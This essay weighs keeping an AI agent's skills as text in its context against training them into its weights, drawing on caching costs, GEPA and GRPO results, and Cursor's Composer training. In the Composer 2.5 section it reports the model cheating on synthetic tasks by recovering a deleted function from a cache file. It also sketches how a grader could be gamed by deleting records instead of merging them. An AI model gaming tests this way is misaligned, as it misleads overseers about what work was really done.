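# Do long contexts and prompt caching remove the need to fine-tune skills into an AI agent's weights?

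## What a skill is and where an agent can keep it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. A program sends the model a prompt, and the model writes a reply that may contain a command to open a file or run a script, for example. The program runs the command and sends back the result, and this repeats until the task is finished. Each round trip is one model call. Models can do much office and programming work this way, but a general-purpose model lacks information about how a particular company wants its work done. Developers supply that information through skills. A skill is a reusable procedure for a kind of task, written as instructions and sometimes bundled with scripts and reference files.

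Products such as Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, supply skills as text that the model reads while it works. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* that the benefit lasts only as long as the text stays in the model's context. They study the alternative of training the model until it behaves as the skill prescribes without seeing the text. People can read, edit and delete a skill stored as text, but they can't do this directly once the skill is spread across billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A skill that people can read and change is called legible, and it is an open question whether legible skills can match trained-in skills on cost, speed and performance.

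Suppose a company has written down how it cleans its spreadsheets: which date format to use, how to merge duplicate customers, what to do about missing invoice numbers, and when to stop and ask someone. The procedure is 3,000 tokens long. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and each is roughly three-quarters of an English word according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, so the document has about 2,250 words. A typical cleaning session takes 20 model calls, which is modest by current standards. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Break the Cache* that research and coding agents routinely make 30 to 50 or more tool calls in a session.

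The company can paste the procedure into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every session. It can save the procedure in a file that the agent opens only when someone brings it a spreadsheet. Or it can train the procedure into the model's weights, so that the model can carry it out without the text. In the first two cases, the procedure is a loaded skill. The weights stay the same, and the model adapts to what it reads, which researchers call in-context learning. In the third case, the procedure is an internalized skill.

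### What the model does with the text

The context window is the text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Recent Claude models have a window of a million tokens, and Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one. The spreadsheet procedure would fill only 0.3 percent of that window, but the agent program has to send it repeatedly. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that the program re-sends the whole conversation with each call because the model retains nothing between calls. Over a 20-call session, it sends the pasted procedure 20 times, for a total of 60,000 tokens of identical text.

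Every call to the model has two phases, which *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes clearly. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the prompt. Each attention layer (the part of the network in which a token draws information from earlier tokens) computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache. Roughly speaking, the key governs how much attention later tokens will pay to this one, and the value is the information they take from it. In the second phase, called decode, the model writes its reply one token at a time. For each new token, it computes a third list, the query, and compares it with all the stored keys to set how much it draws from each value. It also adds the new token's key and value to the cache.

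The phases strain different parts of the hardware. Computing power usually limits prefill, while memory limits decode, because the model repeatedly reads its weights and the KV cache and does little arithmetic in between, a contrast that *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) also draws. The store can be large. Its size in bytes is

2 × L × H × D × S × b

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads in each layer, D the length of each head's list, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number; the 2 covers keys and values. For a model built like Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, Li and colleagues work this out at about 320 KiB per token. The spreadsheet procedure alone would then occupy about 0.9 GiB of memory, and in a standard design the model reads all of it again for every token it writes.

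### Why a cache works only from the beginning

In prompt caching, a provider keeps the KV cache after a call ends. If the next prompt starts with the same text, the provider can reuse the stored keys and values and skip that part of prefill. Storing the start of a prompt for the first time is a cache write, and reusing it is a cache read. Anthropic bills cache reads at 2.5 to 10 percent of the ordinary input price, depending on the model. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation, the cache lasts five minutes by default, each use renews it at no extra charge, and customers can pay more for the write to make it last an hour. If a session starts with nothing cached and its calls are close enough together, the pasted procedure is written once and read 19 times.

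Two requests can share stored keys and values only up to the first token where their prompts differ, as *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025) notes. A token attends to the tokens before it and never to those after it, so its keys and values depend only on the prompt up to that point. Text can therefore be added at the end without invalidating the cache, but changing a word near the top makes every later entry wrong. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues that reusing the cache for an unchanged beginning produces the same output as processing it again, apart from rounding differences, when random sampling is off. It also argues that joining the caches of two fragments processed separately does not produce the same output as processing them together, because the second fragment never attended to the first.

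A timestamp in the first line of a system prompt is enough to invalidate the cache for everything below it. Lumer and colleagues used this effect to get an uncached baseline, putting a random identifier at the top of a 10,000-token system prompt. Compared with that baseline, caching cut the cost of research sessions by 41 to 80 percent across four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On GPT-4o, caching only the system prompt shortened the wait for the first token by 31 percent, but caching the entire conversation lengthened it by 8.8 percent. The researchers suspect that the longer wait came from storing tool results that later calls would not reuse.

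Researchers are trying to loosen the rule. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ATTUNER*, study a method that processes each skill or document once, in isolation, and inserts the stored keys and values into any later prompt at any position. With a single document in the prompt, the loss of quality was often small. With several, it was larger. On MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers draw on more than one document, the share of exactly correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 48 to 35 percent. The stored entries were still usable, and the loss came mostly from how the model divided its attention among them. A small trained correction to the attention queries restored quality to the level of full processing. Chen and colleagues tested this on two small models. Claude's commercial cache still follows the strict rule, and Anthropic states that it does not cache by file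 or segment.

### Loading a skill only when a task needs it

Putting all of a company's procedures in the system prompt soon becomes wasteful, since most sessions need only one or two. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes an alternative called progressive disclosure. Each skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a short description, followed by the full instructions. The folder can also hold other files and scripts.

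At startup, the agent program puts only the skills' names and descriptions into the system prompt. These take about 100 tokens per skill, according to Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation. The spreadsheet procedure might be described as standardizing the company's sales and invoice sheets, for use when a user wants one cleaned or merged. When a user asks the agent to tidy the March sales file, the request fits that description, so the model issues a command that prints SKILL.md. The 3,000 tokens enter the context only then. If SKILL.md refers to a separate file on foreign-currency invoices, the model opens that file only when the March sheet contains some. If the folder holds a script that checks column totals, the agent runs the script and receives the output, but the code never enters the context.

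Anthropic's documentation puts the main instructions at under 5,000 tokens, and the company's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) gives a figure of about 500, so the spreadsheet procedure is fairly long but not unusual.

The loaded text goes at the end of the conversation so far, after the tool definitions, the system prompt and the user's request. When the model opens the file with a command, the text arrives as the result of that command. When Claude Code invokes a skill through its own mechanism, the instructions arrive as a new message. In both cases nothing earlier changes, so the cached beginning still matches. The next call reads that beginning from the cache and processes the 3,000 new tokens, which are then cached for later calls. If an agent program inserted the procedure into the system prompt halfway through a session, the model would have to process the entire conversation again.

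Once loaded, a skill's text stays in the context for the rest of the session, so Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* warns writers to be concise because "every line is a recurring token cost." If the model opens the file on its first call, the procedure is present for the other 19 calls, processed once and read from the cache 18 times. A procedure pasted into the prompt is processed once and read from the cache 19 times. Loading on demand therefore saves almost nothing in a session that uses the skill. The saving comes from sessions that don't use the skill, and it grows with the size of the library. Fifty procedures of this length would add 150,000 tokens to every prompt if pasted, and about 5,000 as descriptions.

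Pasting a procedure at the start of the prompt has a small advantage over loading it on demand. The start of the prompt can be identical from one session to the next, so sessions that run close together can share a cache. A procedure loaded on demand comes after a user request that differs each time, so every new session has to process it again.

### Moving the skill into the weights

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. In imitation, the trainer supplies finished examples, here transcripts of spreadsheets cleaned correctly, and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write what they contain. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a scoring rule checks the resulting sheets, and training makes the choices behind the better attempts more probable. *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reinforcement learning that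 keeps the skill text available afterwards from reinforcement learning that withdraws it during training, so that the model must learn to work without it. Both imitation and reinforcement learning can change all the weights or train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that engineers can attach to a model or remove from it. A normal layer multiplies its input h by a large matrix W, while the adapted layer computes Wh + (α/r)BAh. W stays frozen, and training changes only A and B, two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension r is small; α sets the strength of the correction. The query correction that Chen and colleagues trained has this form and amounts to less than 0.05 percent of the model's parameters.

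Context distillation takes the skill text as its starting point. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, describe the aim as training a student model, which sees only a request x, to match a teacher that sees x together with a context c. For the company, c is the 3,000-token procedure and x is a request with a messy sheet attached. In the usual version the teacher writes answers with the text in view and the student learns to reproduce them without it. The common recipe that Liu and colleagues examine is of this kind, with one model in both roles. Ye and colleagues turn the procedure round. The student writes an answer y without the text, and training then reduces, at each token t, the divergence

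KL( student(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ teacher(· | c, x, y₍<t₎) )

which measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token lie from those of the teacher, given the answer so far. Training on the student's own answers corrects the mistakes that the student actually makes.

### Four pressures to internalize

Critics of loading skills into context tend to raise several objections together. In *SKILL0* (2026), researchers at Zhejiang University, Meituan and Tsinghua University object that retrieval brings in irrelevant guidance, that skill text uses up tokens, and that the model follows the knowledge without acquiring it. They propose reinforcement learning that starts with the full skill text and removes it in stages. These objections involve at least four separate problems, and cheaper context affects some much more than others.

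Most obviously, the company pays for the procedure on every call that includes it. Prompt caching reduces the charge for repeated calls, and loading the procedure on demand limits most of the charge to sessions that involve spreadsheets. A longer context window can hold more text, but the company still pays for that text. Training replaces the recurring charge with a one-off bill, so the comparison depends on the break-even volume, the number of uses after which the savings repay the cost of training.

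Caching shortens only the wait before the first token, by letting the model skip most of prefill. The model still has to read the procedure's keys and values for each token it generates, whether they were cached or freshly computed. Loading the procedure on demand adds another delay, because the model must make a call to open the file. An internalized skill avoids all of these delays.

An agent may also fail to use a skill that is kept as text. It may not open the file, or it may have the procedure in its context and not act on it. Anthropic advises that when a skill seems to lose its influence after the first reply, the text is usually still in context and the model is using other approaches. Caching cannot help with this, because exact reuse gives the model the same keys and values as processing the text afresh, and so leads to the same behavior. Pasting the procedure into the system prompt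 means the model does not have to open a file, but it may still not follow the procedure. Scripts can perform the steps that can be coded, as long as something makes sure they run. Training could in principle reduce both failures, though a trained habit may misfire too, and only tests can show whether training or text is more dependable.

The last pressure is capability that text cannot convey. A clerk who has handled thousands of the company's invoices may see at once that two supplier names belong to the same firm, but be unable to write down how. A small model may also be unable to use advice that suits a large one. Ye and colleagues found that putting knowledge written by a larger model in a smaller model's context made the smaller model perform worse, while distilling it into the weights helped. Cheaper context does not relieve this pressure, and some kinds of training may do little.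 Context distillation trains a student model to behave like a teacher that has the text in its context, so when the two are the same model, it can pass on little beyond what the text already conveys. Reinforcement learning, which uses a score from outside the text, and imitation, which can use the clerk's past corrections, could teach the model what the written procedure leaves out.

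## The case for keeping skills as text in the context

If a model can learn a job by reading about it, a company has little reason to pay for training every time the job changes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a prominent version of this argument in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz. When Kantrowitz suggested that language models cannot keep learning after release, Amodei replied that a model absorbs information over a conversation even though its weights may stay the same. He saw no technical barrier to a context of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime, and thought such a context would fill "many of the gaps" but not all of them (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025).

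In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel said that his video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and asked when a model would learn that way. Amodei compared learning in context to human learning on the job, but called it "a little weaker and a little short term." He said a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. Together with the broad abilities that models get from training, he thought this might be enough for most of what he expects AI to do, though he was not sure. His main example was programming, where an engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context and starts work. Patel objected that code is a written record of the job, and that perhaps few other jobs have one.

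Amodei said that Anthropic trains models on many tasks so that they generalize, without trying to cover every skill. He also said that the company is working on models that keep learning on the job, and that this had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two. His position amounts to putting general ability in the weights and the details of a particular job in the context, which is where the spreadsheet procedure would belong.

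Adding text also leaves the weights unchanged, which avoids the risk of catastrophic forgetting, where new training can overwrite what a model already knows. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports some evidence that the problem is worse in larger language models. The article quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects instead that the algorithms will need a major update.

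### How much experience fits in a context window

How many days of work a context window holds depends on what goes into it. If a worker's day comes to 30,000 tokens of text, a window of 15 million tokens holds 500 days, long enough for a newcomer to become competent at most office jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, also assumes 30,000 tokens of reading a day, but adds 60,000 for the worker's thoughts, which it estimates at 125 words a minute for six hours. It rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year. At that rate, the same window holds 150 days.

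Screenshots take up far more room than text. Epoch AI assumes 250 tokens per image and two images a second, so a million tokens cover about 33 minutes of computer use and 10 million cover nearly six hours. Ten billion would cover about eight months of continuous recording, or nearly three years of eight-hour working days. Amodei's estimate that a million tokens can hold days of learning works for jobs done in text, but it is far too high for a job that the model has to watch on a screen.

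Context windows have also grown more slowly than this view expected. When Epoch AI reported that they were growing 30 times a year, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a window of a million tokens, and recent Claude models have windows of the same size. Amodei told Patel that longer contexts are an engineering problem, because developers have to train models at those lengths and find memory for the KV cache. Li and colleagues calculated that a model built like Llama 3.1 70B needs 320 KiB of cache per token. At that rate, a 15-million-token context would take up 4.9 terabytes for one user, about a third of the fast memory in one of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks. A model with a more compact cache would need less.

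Skills take up much less of the context window than a whole career of learning would, especially when the agent loads them on demand. Someone could doubt that a model will ever learn that much in context and still think skills are best kept as text.

### Notes that pass from one model to the next

Some proponents of long contexts suggest that an agent should finish each task by writing a few short notes that it will always need and detailed documentation that it can look up, so that it doesn't have to keep a full record of its work. The notes stay in the context, like a skill's description, and the documentation stays on disk, like the skill's full instructions.

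Suppose the spreadsheet agent has a window of a million tokens and reserves half of it for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day, filling it takes 500 days. By then the company may have moved to a newer model, which would take over the notes, shorten them and keep adding to them. The company would keep its knowledge as text each time it changed models, and improvements in general ability would come from the developer's ordinary training.

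The difficult part is writing notes that a later model can use. Developers could train for this by giving one model's notes to a fresh copy and testing the copy on both similar and unrelated tasks. They would reward the notes according to how well the copy does, with a penalty for length. The unrelated tasks matter because models sometimes bring up stored notes where they don't belong. This proposed method has no results behind it. The arithmetic also assumes that notes remain useful as they accumulate. Even this method would put one skill, keeping good notes, into the weights.

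### What builders gain from text

People who build agents have a more practical reason to prefer text. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) explains that the agent company Manus had to choose at the start of its project between training its own model from open-source foundations and building on the ability of leading models to learn from context. Ji had trained models from scratch at an earlier startup, and GPT-3 and Flan-T5 had made them irrelevant almost immediately. Manus chose context, which lets it release improvements in hours instead of weeks and benefit when the underlying models improve.

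The spreadsheet company would see the same advantage on a smaller scale. If its finance department changes the date format, someone edits a line in SKILL.md and the next session that loads the file gets the new rule. If the skill were trained into the model's weights, the company would need new examples, another training run and another round of tests. It would also have to train again when it switched models.

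Ji's account also shows that text can be hard to manage. Manus rebuilt its agent framework four times as it found better ways to arrange the context. Leaving failed actions in the context helped the agent avoid repeating them, but the agent also copied patterns that it should have dropped. When it reviewed a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeated similar actions because the earlier ones were still in its context. The post draws on the company's experience and does not compare the product with a trained alternative, so it supports the claim about speed of change better than any claim about quality.

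### Can better instructions match reinforcement learning?

Quick edits would matter little if training produced much better agents. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared a method that rewrites an AI system's prompts with one that adjusts its weights. The training method was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt, called a rollout, against the average of several attempts at the same problem.

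GEPA, the method that rewrites prompts, starts with a simple prompt and runs it on a few training tasks. It records all the text the system produced and any feedback from the grader, such as a compiler's error message or a list of requirements the answer missed. A language model uses this record to diagnose what went wrong and revise the prompt. If the revised prompt scores better on the same tasks, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger set.

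GEPA's gains depended on how it chose which prompt to revise next. It keeps prompts that achieve the best score on at least one task in the larger set, drops those that another prompt beats across the board, and samples from the rest in proportion to how many tasks each one leads. A prompt that handles one awkward case can therefore survive despite a mediocre average score, and later revisions can build on it. Over four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always revised the best prompt so far.

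The main comparison used Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating tasks without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
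| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (contest mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher on five of the six benchmarks, but HotpotQA and HoVer account for nearly all of its lead in the average. On HotpotQA, the original prompt for the second search listed only the input and output fields. GEPA's version explained that the first search usually covers one part of the question and that the second should look for what is missing. For instance, if the first document gave the population of a parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region. A colleague might write the same advice in a skill file. The model could apparently search well enough once the prompt described the task properly.

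GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA, so a better training run might have narrowed the gap. Agrawal and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for the main comparison, and report a similar result when they used GRPO to train all of the weights.

They also tested whether the instructions would work on another model. Without changes, prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2, so about three-quarters of the gain carried over. An adapter trained for Qwen3 8B would not work on GPT-4.1 Mini. This is the best evidence here for Ji's argument about the rising tide, though it covers only one transfer, from a weaker model to a stronger one.

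Later tests have had mixed results. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) applied GEPA to a DeepSeek model on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 85.2 to 90.8 percent, and the average response time fell by 30 percent. A hand-improved prompt gained two points, which could be chance. GEPA found its best prompt in two revisions, and several of the new rules concerned the form of the answer, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. Such rules can raise a score without improving the mathematics, although companies' written procedures also contain many of them. The study reports only one optimization run, so another might do better or worse.

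GEPA can also fail completely. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used it to try to bring Qwen3 8B's rate of endorsing users' actions closer to the human rate. After about 8,000 scored responses, it had found no instruction better than the original. The score recorded only whether the model's verdict matched a person's, which may have given GEPA too little information. On tic-tac-toe, *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found that GEPA made the same model stronger but much more repetitive. In 200 games against one opponent, the number of distinct games fell from 96 to 6. The improvement was modest given this loss of variety, and the paper concludes that closing the remaining gap requires changes to the weights.

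*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes between a method that finds good behavior faster than another and one that can produce behavior the other cannot. GEPA's low rollout counts are evidence of speed. It uses a written account of each failure, while GRPO receives only a number. The paper also mentions a simpler prompt search that was competitive with GRPO, although GRPO did better on some tasks.

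There is a theoretical reason why text might keep up. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) argues that GRPO mostly makes a model more likely to give answers that it could already give. In the ideal solution, the trained model's probability of an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to

p_base(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

where p_base is the original model's probability, R is the reward and β sets how closely training holds the model to its starting point. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and Q is the original chance of a correct answer, then the new chance is

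Q·w / (1 − Q + Q·w), with w = exp(1/β).

When w is 20, a 10 percent chance of success becomes 69 percent, but a 0.1 percent chance becomes only 2 percent, and zero stays at zero. Written instructions can change Q itself. A model is unlikely to guess that the company wants duplicate customers merged under the older account number, but very likely to merge them that way once it has read the rule. Actual training runs may depart from the ideal solution. The argument also gives text no advantage when the model understands a task but performs it unreliably. *Learning, Fast and Slow (2026)* uses both methods, combining GEPA's revised prompts with GRPO's changes to the weights.

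### What the argument assumes

Skills kept as text help only if the model uses that text well, and irrelevant material can disrupt this. Agrawal and colleagues ran the prompt optimizer GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that made results worse. The prompt it found kept the task and the required answer format but scattered facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins among the instructions. GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 fell from 76 to 10 percent, and most of its responses ended with the literal placeholder for the final answer instead of a number. A company is unlikely to write such a prompt on purpose, but an agent's context can easily fill with irrelevant material.

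Long contexts also cause problems. Epoch AI notes that models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes go off course and lose large sums well before their context windows are full. Amodei suggested to Patel that such problems can arise when developers train a model on short contexts and then offer it with longer ones. Manus's tasks average about 50 tool calls, so the original instructions may end up far back in the context. Its agent therefore keeps a to-do list and rewrites it as the work proceeds, which puts the goals back at the end of the context.

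The argument also holds only if people or models can write the knowledge down. Patel's video editors learn his tastes over months, and it is unclear how much of that a style guide could capture. Epoch AI accepts that summaries lose some of what a worker knows. It suggests that models could use idle time to draw better lessons from long records, or that developers could train a KV cache to hold the knowledge directly. A trained cache might preserve more than a written summary, but people could not read or edit it, and being able to do so is one of the main reasons for keeping a skill outside the weights.

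Finally, keeping skills as text is practical only if the agent can read them at low cost. Ji lists the expense of long inputs, even with caching, among the reasons to keep material in files until the agent needs it. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind held back a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because it cost too much to run. A 3,000-token skill adds little cost by comparison, unless the agent uses it very often.

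### Can reading replace changes to the weights?

Some critics think that keeping skills as text will always be limited, however long the context becomes, because a context window can supply information but deep understanding has to be in the weights. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, started from random play and became an expert because training kept changing its weights. The critics argue that a person who spends 20 years in a profession changes in a similar way, and that no collection of notes would let a 15-year-old do the same work.

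The critics offer a thought experiment about a model whose training data contains nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. They predict that even with several textbooks on the subject in its context, the model would fail to solve problems that go beyond them. Their reason is that a model chooses each token by passing information up through a fixed number of layers, and within that pass nothing from a higher layer can return to a lower one. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which depends on other ideas in turn. If this chain is too long for the layers to work through, the model can't understand the textbooks. It could write itself notes, but the critics regard those as more text to interpret from the beginning each time it writes another token.

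Others reply that a model can get around the limit on layers by writing. The upper layers determine which word the model writes, and that word enters the lowest layer on the next pass, so the model can build on its own conclusions. Reasoning models already work through problems this way. A model might explain matrices to itself in terms it already handles well, and the keys and values for that explanation could then partly substitute for new weights. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that help. The critics answer that the model must still understand the new concept within a single pass, however good the explanation is. Each written word also carries only a small part of what the upper layers computed, so information is lost at every step.

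The reply refutes the claim of a strict limit, because a model that writes 1,000 tokens has 1,000 passes to make progress. But it doesn't show that a model can build up a new field efficiently this way. Only an experiment could settle that, and the linear algebra case is a prediction of what it would show.

Most workplace skills are much easier to learn than a new branch of mathematics. The spreadsheet procedure involves dates, duplicate customers and missing invoice numbers, all of which the model could handle before it read the file. The model needs to learn only which of several familiar actions the company prefers. Even the critics accept that learning in context can imitate a small number of training steps. Their objection is more serious when a skill depends on layers of ideas that were absent from the model's training, such as a programming language used only inside one company, whose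 commands make sense only in terms of one another. A company with such a language has good reason to try training, even if it keeps its spreadsheet procedure in a file.

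## The case for training skills into the weights, in whole or in part

Some researchers want agents to work without any skill text. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), whose motto is "Skills at training, zero at inference", raises three objections to keeping skills in the context.

One objection is that retrieval can pick the wrong skill and put misleading advice in front of the model. This applies to systems in which a search program picks skills from a library and adds them to the prompt at each step. The spreadsheet agent might receive the procedure for supplier lists while it is cleaning a customer list, and many of the rules would seem to fit. With progressive disclosure, the model picks the file itself, but it can also choose badly. The objection doesn't apply to a single procedure pasted into the system prompt, because nothing has to be retrieved.

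Skill text also adds tokens at every step, so the overhead grows with the length of the task. Prompt caching reduces this overhead less when a search program swaps skills between steps, because each swap invalidates the cache from that point in the prompt onward.

Lu and colleagues consider their last objection the most serious. They write that a model following a skill description is "executing skills, not learning them," and compare it to a person who always works from instructions and never learns to do the job from memory. They doubt that ordinary reinforcement learning would help. Without the description, the model has too little guidance to discover a long procedure, but if the description is always present, the model never has to work without it. They therefore withdraw the description in stages during training.

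### When following a text differs from having learned a skill

Suppose two agents clean spreadsheets, one by following a procedure in its context and the other from training, and both produce the same result on every sheet the company sends them. Saying that only the second has learned the skill is then just a choice of words, since we still consider accountants competent when they look up the tax tables. One agent may cost more to run, but that repeats the objection about tokens.

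The two agents come apart when the text is missing. The first agent may not have opened the file, or its program may have shortened a long conversation and dropped the procedure. Lu and colleagues build a test of this into their training. For each skill file k, they run the current model on matching tasks with and without the text and compute

Δₖ = accuracy with the skill − accuracy without it

The method drops a file when Δₖ is zero or less. It also lowers the number of files allowed from one stage to the next. With six files and three stages, the limits would be six, three and zero, so a file can be dropped even if it still helps.

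A Δₖ of zero shows that the model no longer benefits from the text, but not that it learned what the text prescribes. Δₖ would also be zero if the file were useless or if the model had found another way to score well. For example, if the grader checked only the number of customers left in a sheet, the model could learn to delete duplicates instead of merging them, and Δₖ would still fall to zero.

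The two agents could also differ when a task calls for part of a skill but doesn't match the skill's description. If a user asks for a chart of sales by customer and doesn't mention cleaning the data, the agent with the written procedure may never open it, and the same customer may appear twice in the chart. A trained agent might merge the duplicates out of habit, but it might also merge two branches that the user wanted to compare. It is harder to guess which agent would do better in a case that nobody foresaw. The agent with the written procedure can reason from the purpose stated there, while the trained agent may have learned either a sound general practice or only a pattern that happened to fit its training examples.

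If the rule changes, the trained agent becomes the worse choice, because it keeps following the old rule until someone retrains it. A company whose rules change often may prefer an agent that reads them from its context.

### What Cursor trains into its models

The company behind Cursor, a program in which AI agents help developers write software, has more practical reasons for training. It began with other companies' models and now also trains its own, called Composer. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, explained the reasons in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

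Cassano said that the exact behavior of some of Composer's tools is "very hard to succinctly describe" to a model, and that training can "bake in" the best way to use them. For example, Composer can search a codebase for an exact string or by meaning, and a developer learns from many searches which is likely to work. Composer still receives a prompt, but Cassano thinks it would work without one, though he offered no measurement of this.

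He also compared a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space. Cursor cares only about software engineering inside Cursor, so it wants to use all of that space for one job, which lets it serve a cheaper model. This is a good reason to specialize a model, but a specialized model can also read skill files, so any particular skill could still go in either the weights or a file.

Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied infrastructure for the training, said in the same interview that prompting can take a product only so far. Fireworks sells this service, so it benefits when companies agree. Even so, Dzhulgakov described companies starting with an off-the-shelf model and prompting, then training later, once they have data from real use. Cassano recommended training to companies that generate many tokens and have a product to optimize against, but the spreadsheet company may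 meet neither condition.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on text that was mostly code. The team then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions with the same tools that the product uses. It rewarded good code and good work habits, and penalized behavior such as adding items to a to-do list and leaving them unfinished. Sometimes it made a tool stricter than the real one so that the model would learn to call it precisely. Training also produced bad habits at one point, when the model began to use only the terminal and to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and the team added rewards to correct such behavior.

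On CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineering work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 percent and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software problems, is harder to interpret. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 percent in Cursor's agent program and Composer 2 scored 73.7, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 in its own setup. The base model may have scored about eight points lower because Cursor's program was unfamiliar, and training may have made up the difference, which would fit Cassano's argument about tools. A fuller prompt might also have recovered some of those points, since Cursor asked the models to solve the issue without telling them to write or run tests. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, Composer 2 scored 61.7 percent, well above even Moonshot's own figure of 50.8 for Kimi K2.5. Cursor did not test Kimi K2.5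 with a carefully written guide to its tools, which would have been the most useful comparison here.

It did compare training with prompting for one skill, summarizing work in progress. When an agent's context fills up, developers commonly prompt a model to condense it. Composer instead learned to write these summaries during reinforcement learning. One attempt could include several stretches of work joined by summaries, and the final reward applied to the summaries as well as the code, so training made summaries that lost something important less likely. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the trained summaries consistently led to fewer errors than separate prompted ones and used far fewer tokens. Cassano said the skill lets a model with a 200,000-token window work through millions of tokens. Some supporters of long contexts want to train much the same skill, so that agents can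 leave better notes.

The team also addressed the theory that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give. Composer 2 improved both on average and when the team counted the best of several attempts, which they take as a sign that it could solve more problems. But this result is also consistent with the theory. If training raises the chance of success on a hard task from 0.1 to 2 percent, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from under 2 percent to more than 25 percent, even though the model could already find the answer before training.

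### From Composer 2 to Composer 2.5

In December 2026, the newest version on Cursor's *Composer* page was Composer 2.5, which has the same Kimi K2.5 base. Part of its training turned short pieces of text into habits. An attempt at a long task can include hundreds of tool calls, so one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final reward. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the team inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a reminder listing the available tools, and then applied on-policy context distillation to that turn alone, with the hint as the context.

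Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 percent on a harder version of CursorBench, compared with 52.2 for Composer 2. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and it doesn't separate their effect from that of the hints. The model learned to cheat on some of those tasks. When asked to rebuild a feature that the team had removed from working code, it once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. The team needed monitoring tools to discover such tricks, whereas anyone who opens a skill file can see a bad instruction in it.

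Cursor uses developers' reactions to Composer's work as a training signal and releases an improved version of the model several times a day. This weakens Ji's claim that changing the context takes hours while changing the model takes weeks. But the method requires many users and, as Cassano pointed out, a model good enough that they keep using it. It also trains the model on whether users seem satisfied, so it is a poor way to replace one written rule with another.

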